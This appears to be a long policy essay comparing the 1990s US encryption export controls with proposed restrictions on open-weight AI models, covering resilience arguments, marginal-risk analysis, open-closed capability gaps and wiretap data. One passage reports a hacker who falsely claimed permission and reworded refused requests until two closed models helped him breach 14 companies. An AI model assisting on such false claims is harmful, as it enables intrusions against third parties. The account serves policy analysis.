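The security lesson doesn't fully apply to open-weight models either. When volunteers find a flaw in an open-source web server, the people who run the server can install a fix that stops attackers from exploiting it. But an attacker can keep using an old copy of an open-weight model even after researchers find a better way to make it refuse dangerous requests.

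### How supporters of controls answer

Some supporters of AI controls reject the comparison with encryption because the harm is different. Amodei, replying to the letter for Anthropic, also disputed its claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. These are good objections to assuming that the benefits of open AI must outweigh the dangers, as they did for encryption. But they don't address the argument about copying, because a more dangerous file is just as easy to copy.

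Others accept that software can't be contained once it has been copied, and conclude that control has to come before release. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing takes this approach, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing open weights in tiers. The crypto wars are a poor test of this idea because academics had already published the important methods by the 1990s, leaving little to hold back, while the developer of a new AI model can still withhold its weights.

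Controls applied before release still have to cover every developer who can build a dangerous model. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds and China doesn't adopt similar rules, American rules would give roughly six months before open-weight models caught up.

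Alexander takes misuse seriously but would not push for a ban on open weights yet. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably come first, and governments would then panic and ban open weights. He admits that bioterrorism may be too rare, and AI progress too fast, for this warning to come in time. A ban after the first attack would also leave already released models in circulation, and would face the same problem of foreign copies as a ban today. Waiting is therefore safe only if the models released before that attack can't enable a much worse one.

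Gomes accepts the argument about copying, so he would leave weights widely available and build checks into the chips that run them. An international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. The experience of the 1990s is not evidence that this would fail, because chips are hard to copy. The argument that software can't be contained can therefore end up supporting more intrusive controls on hardware. Gomes's proposal would give governments a new point of control over computing, which is what Coin Center opposes.

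### What a larger harm changes

The argument about copying still holds when the potential harm is larger. Leaks may even be more serious, since one copy in the wrong hands could be enough to cause that harm. But the larger harm changes the value of delay. Six months without a dangerous model could save many lives if governments used the time to prepare, but would otherwise help little.

The argument about defenders depends more on the kind of harm than on its size. Defenders would still need good models to find and fix software flaws even if a cyberattack could be very damaging, but good models would help them less against a biological attack because vaccines take so long to deploy.

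The speech argument gets weaker as the harm grows, because EFF accepts that real dangers can justify some limits. But even a very large danger would not justify restricting one company's model while leaving equally dangerous models unrestricted.

The possibility of catastrophic misuse weakens the case for technology without a control point more than it weakens the other arguments. Coin Center weighs the danger of concentrated power against that of a few criminal syndicates, and a group that could start a pandemic would be far more dangerous than those syndicates. But AI that could give small groups that power could also make governments and large companies much more powerful, so the danger of concentrated power may grow as well.

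## The case for resilience instead of restriction

Some opponents of AI controls agree that terrorists and hackers could do serious harm with AI models. They think governments should mostly avoid restricting the models and focus on resilience, which means making attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defended this view in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its developers don't foresee, and that this could justify "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products.

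Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argues that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They accept that this delay offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations.

### What counts as extraordinary

Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", so Narayanan and Kapoor did. In their view, government action becomes more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

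- It responds to harms that officials expect, not to harms that anyone has demonstrated.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

They don't rule out such action, but they want a stronger justification for each feature it has, especially if a less restrictive measure would also work. The order against Anthropic, which came a month after their essay, had all three features. Officials acted on what users might do, the burden fell on the company and its foreign customers, and the order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary. An act of Congress requiring tests before release would have only the first two.

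They set a high bar partly because nobody can estimate the risk well. The 2025 essay rejects cost-benefit calculations that use guessed probabilities, because there are no similar past events to base them on, and adds that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But if the harm is a pandemic, a government can't wait for someone to demonstrate it. It also needs some idea of the risk to decide how much to spend on resilience.

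### Why nonproliferation is brittle

Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single barrier, restricted access to the models. If someone leaks the weights, or a technical breakthrough makes training much cheaper, that barrier fails for every kind of attack at once. The damage will be worse if governments have neglected other defences.

Advocates of resilience think nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Even so, enforcement took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and rival states can match the best models within months.

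In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why the barrier would weaken over time. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so a government can keep track of the few companies that do it. But the cost of reproducing any particular ability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. If the worry is that a model could help a novice to engineer smallpox, the government has to watch more and more people as the necessary hardware shrinks from a data centre to a gaming computer. Toner compares this to a world where nuclear bombs need less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect because soil naturally contains a little of it.

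Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect controls to escalate, from open-weight models to hosted ones and then to licences for each release. They want supporters of controls to say in advance where they would stop. One of their historical examples is encryption, where the government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Another is a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Its first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The bill is in some ways a closer precedent than encryption because it concerned weapons know-how, though nobody could kill millions of people with those instructions.

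### Defences for software and biology

The early internet also gave attackers a sudden advantage, and for a while 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and distributing fixes faster. Some of the automatic testing tools, which have been free to download for years, find flaws on a scale no human could match. Narayanan and Kapoor think these tools helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems.

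They now want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, which can't easily pay for it themselves. They don't expect this to happen automatically. They also concede that government intervention might have reduced the damage in the internet's early years, and that restricting the most advanced models may help in the short run.

They have less faith in training models to refuse harmful requests. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, so the 2025 essay recommends better email filters and browser protections. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with little skill who used two closed models to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, one model flagged a single violation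 and the other flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. The case shows that hosting a model doesn't guarantee much protection, though the developers could at least have closed his account if they had noticed him.

For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill that an attacker needs besides information. They propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps in the defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

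A law that forced DNA suppliers to screen their orders would have two of the features that Narayanan and Kapoor call extraordinary, because it would respond to an expected harm and burden companies that hadn't caused it. It would still be much narrower than keeping a general-purpose model from everyone, but it might be easy to evade. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that the physical barriers to bioweapons are weakening, partly because attackers can split an order into fragments or use suppliers that don't screen. Better rules could close some of these gaps, but they would have to cover foreign suppliers, much as AI controls would have to cover foreign developers.

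### Marginal risk

Both authors had earlier helped to develop a method for judging whether open models make misuse worse. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. To estimate it for a particular kind of misuse, an analyst would:

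1. specify who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the attack;
2. describe the risk that already exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

A model that explains facts about a virus from Wikipedia, for instance, adds little at step 4. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six don't show by themselves that open models increase the risk. The researchers point out that this doesn't make the studies wrong, and it also doesn't show that the risk is low.

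The method can also count against open models. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a phone and share the result. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low because free tools already existed, defenders could use them too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so the 2024 rating is weak evidence of today's risk.

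Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves out dangers nobody has thought of and doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits. The choice of baseline can also mislead. If an analyst compares each new open model only with the previous one, every release may look harmless even though ten together have greatly increased the risk.

### The 2024 US review and what has changed

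The US government adopted a version of this method in 2024. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department to assess open-weight models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, that July. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now, but collect evidence and keep the option to restrict future models.

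NTIA said, for example, that the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials if someone with a relevant master's degree could use a model to make a weapon, with materials from a specialist supplier that faced no legal restrictions. NTIA acknowledged that, under its approach, evidence of a danger might appear only after developers had released the models that caused it. To get earlier warning, it wanted the government to test closed models and measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it.

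At the time, NTIA thought no model, open or closed, helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. That judgement is over two years old, and the models it described are long out of date.

US policy still mostly leaves open weights alone. The voluntary review that the White House settled on in August 2026 excludes American open-weight models, though they might face it later if their abilities jump, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. This is close to what NTIA recommended, except that NTIA wanted test results published as far as possible. The White House had no plans to publish even the rules of the review, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

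### How much time a restriction could buy

The main objection to relying on resilience is that the defences aren't ready. Amodei argues that vaccines can take years. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* similarly argues that openly releasing models able to help make bioweapons would cause many deaths in expectation, because measures such as much better DNA screening are not in place. Even someone who expects controls to fail eventually might want them in the meantime.

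The value of this depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, which estimates the lag in hacking by comparing two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole computer networks. In one, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

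The short tasks are better evidence than the simulated attacks, because AISI had fewer networks than tasks to test on, and the networks lacked the active defenders that real attackers often face. AISI thought it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it hadn't tried to get their best performance. It also warned that the result applies only to hacking and doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

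Toner calls this kind of gap an "adaptation buffer", a period when governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She would lengthen it by keeping the most advanced models private for a while, and use the time to train critical infrastructure operators, stockpile protective equipment and develop drugs that work against many viruses.

Four to seven months is long enough to fix many known software flaws but probably not to replace the old systems in hospitals and power stations, let alone to develop a vaccine. In April 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If open-weight models were about six months behind in biology too, that buffer ended in the autumn. She admits a buffer may be too short to prevent a catastrophe, but still thinks preparing is a better use of effort than trying to restrict access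 indefinitely.

A longer delay would be worth much more, but it would require Chinese developers to hold back their weights as well.

### Agreement with the other two positions

Supporters of resilience agree with supporters of controls that the biological threat is real and that nobody can recall released weights. Narayanan and Kapoor think voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents adaptation as a complement to limits on AI's spread.

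Toner thinks Hendrycks and colleagues want to restrict access indefinitely, although they describe nonproliferation as a way to gain time for defences. She finds that many other supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two, which is close to her own view. The remaining disagreement is over what to do if the defences aren't ready when the time runs out. Toner would then accept the models spreading, while Amodei would withhold any model that failed its tests.

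Supporters of resilience agree with those who cite the crypto wars that software is hard to contain, that defenders need good tools, and that controls concentrate power. But Toner criticises open-source advocates who stop arguing once they have shown that controls would fail, because the danger is still there. Resilience also requires a lot from governments, including new laws and money.

### Whether governments will leave the models alone

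Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the US government is good at building resilience. Congress would have to pass laws and provide funds, and many agencies would have to cooperate. But a president acting alone can restrict an AI company, and people may find it satisfying to put the burden on the companies that created the risk.

In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht thinks restriction is coming for this reason, whatever its merits. He expects officials to react to one alarming incident after another until companies need permission to host, release or export a model. A safeguard that only lowers the risk may satisfy a company but not an intelligence official. The government already had considerable informal control over hosted models. By July, it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access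 to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

Leicht doesn't think the crypto wars show that the government will lose a fight over AI. Encryption was "so mercurial as to escape any grasp", whereas AI companies need huge data centres, steady investment and the government's goodwill. A government could also use the best AI to watch for anyone trying to catch up. These are good reasons to expect that it can control American developers, but weaker ones to expect that it can control models from China or weights people have already downloaded.

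He dislikes the prospect and would tolerate a good deal more misuse to let more people benefit from the best models. But he thinks the case for security is too strong to defeat directly, so opponents should try to spread the power among several institutions. He wants Congress to pass a basic law soon, civilian agencies to stay involved, and independent organisations to become better at testing models than the intelligence agencies are.

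Leicht also advises defenders of open weights to fund research into removing dangerous abilities from a model so thoroughly that users can't easily train them back in. If that worked, a developer could publish the weights of a very capable model without giving attackers those abilities, and mandatory testing would no longer amount to a ban on open release.

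## What officials said encryption would enable, and what happened

The argument for treating AI differently starts from the idea that encryption can hide a crime but can't supply the means to commit one. Contrary to what some people assume, US officials in the 1990s repeatedly told Congress that encryption could cost lives on a large scale, and they mentioned airliners, wars and weapons of mass destruction.

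### The warnings

Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, warned about encryption most persistently. In July 1997 he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that unbreakable encryption would let "drug lords, spies, terrorists and even violent gangs" conspire with impunity (*Encryption Statement of Louis J. Freeh*, 1997). He gave examples of crimes the FBI had prevented by listening in. A group in New York had planned to bomb the United Nations building, two road tunnels and a federal office block, and agents broke up the plot while its members were mixing the explosives. In another case, the FBI used surveillance to stop two men who meant to kidnap, molest and kill a boy.

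Others at the Justice Department worried about stored records. One witness, in *1997 Congressional Hearings*, imagined agents seizing a terrorist's computer but being unable to read his targets or the names of his accomplices. Robert Litt, a senior department lawyer, had used the "little black books" that police found on drug dealers to prosecute them, and he expected electronic organisers to replace the books. In *Testimony of Robert S. Litt* (1998), he explained that the police couldn't just try every key, because 14,000 computers had taken more than four months to read one message with a 56-bit key, and 128-bit products were already common.

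The National Security Agency (NSA) feared that encryption would undermine its interception of foreign communications. Its deputy director, William Crowell, told a House committee that this work had "helped shorten global wars and averted regional ones" (*excerpt from William P. Crowell*, 1997, posted to a mailing list). In her *Statement for the Record* (1999), his successor, Barbara McNamara, cited the Battle of Midway, which the US Navy won in 1942 partly because American codebreakers had learned of the Japanese plan. She warned that lifting the export controls immediately would make it harder to catch terrorists and people spreading weapons of mass destruction. The deputy defence secretary, in *Statement by The Honorable John J. Hamre*, said the government could not put strong encryption in the hands of "terrorists, drug cartels, or battlefield foes".

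Midway is an odd example, because the Japanese navy had its own codes and didn't need an American product. McNamara's better point was that foreign targets that had never bothered to encrypt might start once ordinary software did it for them.

She also asked Congress not to confuse the NSA's needs with those of the police, and the difference matters for the comparison with AI. Police who can't read a suspect's files after a crime may fail to convict him, but an intelligence agency that can't read messages beforehand may fail to prevent an attack and all the harm it does. Interception had given such warnings before. The National Research Council's 1996 report mentions a Chicago gang that planned to shoot down an airliner on Libya's behalf until wiretaps exposed the plot.

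So officials did present encryption as a catastrophic danger, in the sense that it might keep them from preventing a catastrophe. They did not claim in any of this testimony that it would help anyone build the bomb.

### Denning and Baugh's survey

The administration had been unwilling to list the cases in which encryption had obstructed the police. Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown computer scientist who had long supported the controls, set out to collect them with William Baugh, a vice president of a defence contractor. The National Strategy Information Center, a Washington think tank, had invited the study.

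*Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1997) describes how Denning and Baugh collected their cases. In late February 1997 they began emailing a questionnaire to a list for investigators of high-tech crime, a list for intelligence specialists, and many individuals, some of whom passed it on. They also asked the FBI, approached investigators at an FBI conference in March, and talked informally to people they knew in law enforcement, including some abroad. They left out national security cases, which were classified.

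The report described more than 20 incidents, according to *Encryption expert revises views* (Garfinkel, 1997). In most, encryption had not stopped the investigation. Some suspects handed over their keys, sometimes in a plea bargain, or left them on a disk. Investigators sometimes guessed passwords or found a weakness elsewhere in the system. A company that recovered data for the police said it could get into 80 to 85 per cent of files protected by popular commercial software. In other cases the police relied on printed copies, witnesses or hidden microphones.

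In two of Freeh's four examples of the harm encryption was already doing, investigators had managed to read the encrypted files. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, had encrypted his files with ordinary commercial software, using his Russian code name as the key. An investigator broke the codes with software from AccessData. Ramzi Yousef had encrypted files on his laptop about a plot to blow up 11 American airliners. The authorities read them, and could have convicted him on unencrypted evidence alone.

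A few investigations did fail, including two into stolen intellectual property and one into counterfeiting. Even successful decryption could take months or years, and in a few cases it cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Delay matters most when an attack may be coming. *Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace* (1999), Denning and Baugh's longer account of their research, describes a Bolivian group that had murdered four US Marines. Experts had 24 hours to decrypt files from the group's safe house and did so in 12.

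The FBI's computer forensics team thought it had encountered encryption in 5 or 6 per cent of about 2,000 cases in 1996. From this they estimated that there were 500 to 1,000 such cases a year worldwide, growing by 50 to 100 per cent annually. Freeh gave Congress a figure of 7 per cent, but his included files that merely had a password. When the FBI began keeping proper records in April 1998, only 12 of the first 299 cases, or 4 per cent, involved encryption.

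Denning told Garfinkel that she no longer had a position on what the government should do. Her survey is good evidence that encryption rarely stopped the police once they had a suspect and his computer. It is much weaker evidence about how often encryption kept them from learning of a plot in the first place, because investigators can't report plots they never heard about. Denning and Baugh stressed that most of their evidence came from seized computers, not wiretaps.

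### Aum Shinrikyo

One of their cases involved Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that had already used a chemical weapon in the Tokyo subway attack. It began as a yoga circle in 1984. According to Kanagawa Prefectural Police's *オウム真理教について*, members murdered a lawyer and his family in 1989, and the cult became more extreme after all 25 of its candidates lost in the 1990 parliamentary election. It set up front companies to buy chemicals and made sarin, a nerve gas, on its own premises. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring about 140.

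On 20 March 1995, cult members left bags of sarin on the floors of Tokyo subway trains and pierced them with sharpened umbrellas. They killed 13 people, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020. Police then searched the cult's compound and found nerve gas ingredients, bacterial cultures, and computer disks labelled with the name of its "Science and Technology Ministry", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Police Probe Focuses on Sect’s In-House Corps of Elite Scientists* (1995).

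Denning and Baugh report that the cult had encrypted its computer records with RSA, a public-key system, and that the authorities read them after finding the key on a floppy disk. The files reportedly included plans to use weapons of mass destruction in Japan and the United States. This account needs some caution because they cite no source for it and write only that the evidence "was said to be crucial".

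If the account is right, a better-hidden key might have kept the police from learning about further attacks while some cult members were still free. But encryption doesn't explain why the police failed to prevent the subway attack, since they seized the disks only afterwards. There had been plenty of unencrypted warnings. The cult's leader had been talking about sarin in sermons since April 1993, and a group of lawyers reported this to the police a year later, before the Matsumoto attack. On 1 January 1995, sarin residue near the compound was front-page news, as the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan recounts.

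Key escrow would probably not have helped, because Aum had little reason to choose an escrowed product. The cult's scientists would have made the sarin just as well without encrypting their records.

### What the wiretap figures show

Since 2000, the year most of the export controls ended, US courts have counted the wiretaps that encountered encryption. For more than a decade, Freeh looked badly wrong. Investigators got past the encryption in all 109 such wiretaps between 2000 and 2011, according to The Verge Today's *Government wiretaps foiled by encryption for the first time*.

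Wiretaps still rarely encountered encryption in 2015, when the FBI was again campaigning against it. Only six of the 1,403 wiretaps that federal judges authorised that year encountered encryption, as The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) pointed out. State wiretaps encountered it seven times, down from 22 the year before. Encryption kept investigators from reading the messages in all seven state cases and four of the six federal ones, according to the official text quoted in Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016).

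Then the numbers rose steeply. The 2020 figures below come from *Warranted Wiretapping*, a summary by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder. The last two rows come from the wiretap reports of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the latest of which is *Wiretap Report 2025*.

| Year | State and federal wiretaps that met encryption | Number investigators could not read |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 13 | 11 |
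| 2020 | 398 | 383 |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 |

The drop in 2025 is misleading because judges authorised 24 per cent fewer wiretaps than in 2024. Encryption turned up in 30 per cent of the 1,735 wiretaps authorised in 2025, compared with 0.3 per cent in 2015. The true share for 2025 is probably higher, since prosecutors had not yet reported on 329 of them.

Freeh was therefore right that investigators would lose access to many conversations, but wrong about when. Denning and Baugh had predicted in 1997 that much would depend on the encryption companies built into popular products, because many criminals would use that and not bother to install anything else. Many probably did rely on built-in encryption once messaging apps began to encrypt by default.

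It is harder to say whether this has devastated the fight against crime, as Freeh said it would. Police linked 5,633 arrests to wiretaps in 2025, 3 per cent more than the year before, even though the number of wiretaps fell. But the total doesn't show how many arrests police missed, or how many of the arrests they made came from wiretaps they could read.

### What the figures leave out

The most obvious gap in the wiretap counts is wiretaps that nobody requested. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, called the low counts a fallacy because agents who expected a suspect to use encryption did not pursue the wiretap at all (The Intercept, *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories*, 2015). An FBI spokesman later told reporters much the same, saying that agents did not waste time on "fruitless endeavors" (The Washington Times, 2016).

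This is plausible, and the number of authorised wiretaps fell from 4,148 in 2015 to 1,735 in 2025, but encryption is only one possible reason. Nearly all of the fall was in wiretaps listed under drug offences, and the Administrative Office attributes the latest drop to a cleared backlog at the drug agency, government shutdowns, and changed priorities and staff losses at Homeland Security. Hess's argument also makes the forecast hard to test. Freeh had cited a rise in frustrated intercepts from 5 to 12 as evidence of a growing problem, but when the official count later fell, the FBI said the count didn't matter.

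The figures could also exaggerate the harm. A suspect who encrypts his messages may still say something incriminating on an ordinary call. Denning and Baugh had asked the government to record whether each investigation succeeded despite the encryption, and how much time and money investigators spent because of it. Nearly thirty years later, the yearly summary still gives only the number of wiretaps that encountered encryption and the number that could not be decrypted. It also leaves out locked phones, which the FBI counted separately. The FBI later admitted that its count was wrong.

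Most importantly, the wiretap figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts leave out foreign intelligence surveillance. About half of the wiretaps counted in 2025 were for drug offences, so the figures mostly cover concealed crime, and we can learn almost nothing from them about lost warnings of an attack or a war. The Congressional Research Service's *The Encryption Debate* (1998) described the intelligence agencies' concerns as "necessarily shrouded in secrecy", and we still can't check the forecasts of Crowell and McNamara against the public record. The NSA may have lost a great deal of intelligence or found other ways to collect it.

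### Concealing an attack and enabling one

Encryption made it harder to detect attacks with bombs, nerve gas or disease in time, but it gave terrorists no new way to carry them out. It can, however, be used for extortion. Denning and Baugh had heard of employees who encrypted company data and demanded money for the key, and ransomware gangs later built a large criminal business on the same method.

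A simple formula shows why the difference matters:

expected deaths per year = (attempts per year by groups able to carry out an attack) × (share of attempts that nobody stops) × (deaths per attack)

Encryption mainly raises the middle term, the chance that the authorities fail to stop an attempt, which can't go above 1. Suppose a capable group attempts an attack once a century and the authorities stop three attempts in four. An attack then succeeds about once every 400 years. If encryption left the authorities unable to stop any attempts, one would succeed about every 100 years. The risk would be four times as high, and raising the middle term couldn't increase it further.

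A fourfold increase is substantial, and the increase would be a hundredfold if the authorities had been stopping 99 attempts in 100. The NSA's warnings were therefore strongest if intercepts were stopping most attacks and nothing else could replace them. Denning and Baugh's cases suggest that the police often had a substitute, at least once they had a suspect. Aum's purchases and sermons were visible without decrypting anything.

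A tool that supplied missing expertise would raise the number of capable groups, and perhaps the deaths per attack, and neither is as near its upper limit. If ten times as many groups could make a weapon, the risk would be ten times as high even if the authorities stopped the same share of attempts. They would also have ten times as many plots to find, so they would probably stop a smaller share.

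## Why the encryption export controls were abandoned

The United States might have dropped its encryption controls because nobody could enforce them, or because the harm from exporting encryption looked small beside the benefits. The greater harm that AI might do would change the result only in the second case. There is evidence for both explanations. They are hard to separate because the controls became expensive largely by failing to keep strong encryption off the foreign market.

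### PGP

People who argue that the export controls were unenforceable usually cite Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program that Philip Zimmermann released in the early 1990s. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann said he would share the code only with other Americans, but it soon spread around the world. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993. In 1996, prosecutors in California announced that they would not charge him, and gave no reason.

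Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the end of the controls. MIT Press published PGP's source code in a typeface that computers could easily scan and turn back into software. The government, which claimed power only over code in electronic form, never challenged the publisher. In March 1998 Network Associates, an American company that had bought Zimmermann's business, announced that it had arranged for a Swiss company to write its own version of PGP from a printed book. A Dutch firm sold the result under the PGP name, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

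The rules could not keep strong encryption from a determined person, but this may not have bothered the people who made policy. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, report interviews with about a dozen participants in the dispute over key escrow. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, called PGP "background noise". Dorothy Denning, who advised the FBI, thought it had no effect because ordinary people found it too hard to use. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer until 1994, said the agency would gladly have let amateurs write what they liked if every company earning more than $10 million a year had stayed out of encryption. The agency expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit.

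The former officials were recalling these events more than twenty years later, and they may not want to admit that one programmer beat them. But the dates support their recollections, since PGP was already abroad in 1993 and the government kept its export controls for years afterwards.

Open-source software was probably a bigger problem for the export controls than PGP. The rules depended on an identifiable company making and selling each finished product. If volunteers published an operating system without encryption, foreign programmers could add it themselves, and the government had no manufacturer to refuse a licence to.

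### Foreign products and lost sales

Officials admitted that foreigners could get strong encryption, but said that few used it. An industry trade association responded by counting products, and in 1993 it found 143 foreign ones, slightly more than the 133 American ones. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries eighteen months earlier. At least 167 of the 805 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. The researchers had bought or downloaded many foreign products over the years and thought that these were, on average, about as good as American ones.

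Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the survey, and two of its five authors worked for Network Associates. The count is fairly trustworthy because the survey lists the products. But it measures how many products were for sale, while officials were disputing how many people used them. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which had an interest in defending the controls, found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were weaker than advertised. The agencies also conceded that customers often couldn't tell, so these products could still take sales from American companies.

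Lance Hoffman's team presented its findings to Congress on 10 June 1999, three months before Vice President Gore announced the change of policy. George Washington University's page for the *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* describes the project as "arguably leading to changes" in the rules. That is possible, but in April a House committee had already approved a bill to loosen them.

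The best-known estimate of the economic damage came from the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, which projected in 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy $35–96 billion by 2002. Only part of this was lost sales of encryption. The rest came from slower growth in businesses that depended on encryption, savings that companies would miss by using the internet less, and indirect effects. Nobody could check the forecast, because it assumed that the policy would stay the same, and the policy changed.

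The case of Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is firmer evidence. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported Netscape or Microsoft browsers, and within about four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most 10 per cent of its revenue, so American companies had lost the chance to sell a whole banking system because of one component.

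Jarvis and Martin conclude that industry's fear of losing foreign sales was the decisive reason the government gave up key escrow. Baker told them that "nobody looked too closely" at the argument that escrow would hurt those sales. He thought foreign customers might have accepted escrow if the keys had stayed in their own countries, but nobody would trust the NSA's judgment of what would sell. Companies could therefore win the political argument without proving how many sales they would lose.

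Their conclusion also applies only indirectly to the export rules, which outlasted the main push for escrow by about two years. The administration had been using export permission to reward companies that promised key recovery, so the rules lost one of their purposes once few people expected key recovery to succeed.

### How the National Research Council weighed the harms

Congress requested the National Research Council's 1996 report, which took the panel eighteen months. Thirteen of the sixteen members received security clearances. Many were former officials, and opponents of the controls expected the panel to back the administration. But according to Diffie and Landau's *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, the panel concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages.

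The panel's conclusion is the best evidence that the controls were abandoned because the harm was too small, but it is ambiguous. The panel also thought that widespread use of encryption was eventually inevitable, so it was weighing the benefits against harms that the government could at most postpone. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually rather than abolishing them, starting with products that used the 56-bit standard. It also wanted the government to stop promoting key escrow aggressively until someone had shown that it worked.

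The administration took only part of this advice, and it tied looser controls on 56-bit encryption exports to key recovery. The panel's other recommendations had no visible effect for some time.

The industry's own figures put the cost of the controls at $35–96 billion over five years, or about $7–19 billion a year. To justify that cost at the $7 million per life that Richard Posner used, the controls would have needed to save roughly 1,000 to 2,700 lives every year, before counting any loss of privacy or security. Ramzi Yousef's plot against 11 airliners might have killed a few thousand people, but only once, and investigators read his encrypted files anyway. The hypothetical control on attacks that kill 10 million people, with its expected saving of 1,000 lives a year, would meet the lower figure. A catastrophic harm could therefore have justified the controls, provided that they reduced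 it by that much.

### Congress

From 1996, members of Congress introduced bills to loosen the controls, but none became law. By 1999 the main House bill, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, had 257 co-sponsors, a clear majority but fewer than the 290 votes needed to override a veto. Three committees approved versions that loosened the controls, while the Armed Services and Intelligence committees rewrote the bill to give the president more power to restrict exports. All five versions went to the Rules Committee on 23 July, which took no further action.

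The administration's defeat was therefore uncertain, but Congress was clearly moving toward looser controls. In 1997 Senator John McCain sponsored a bill that encouraged key recovery. A Senate committee approved his 1999 bill, which would have lifted export controls on 64-bit products immediately and on products using a new 128-bit standard by 2002.

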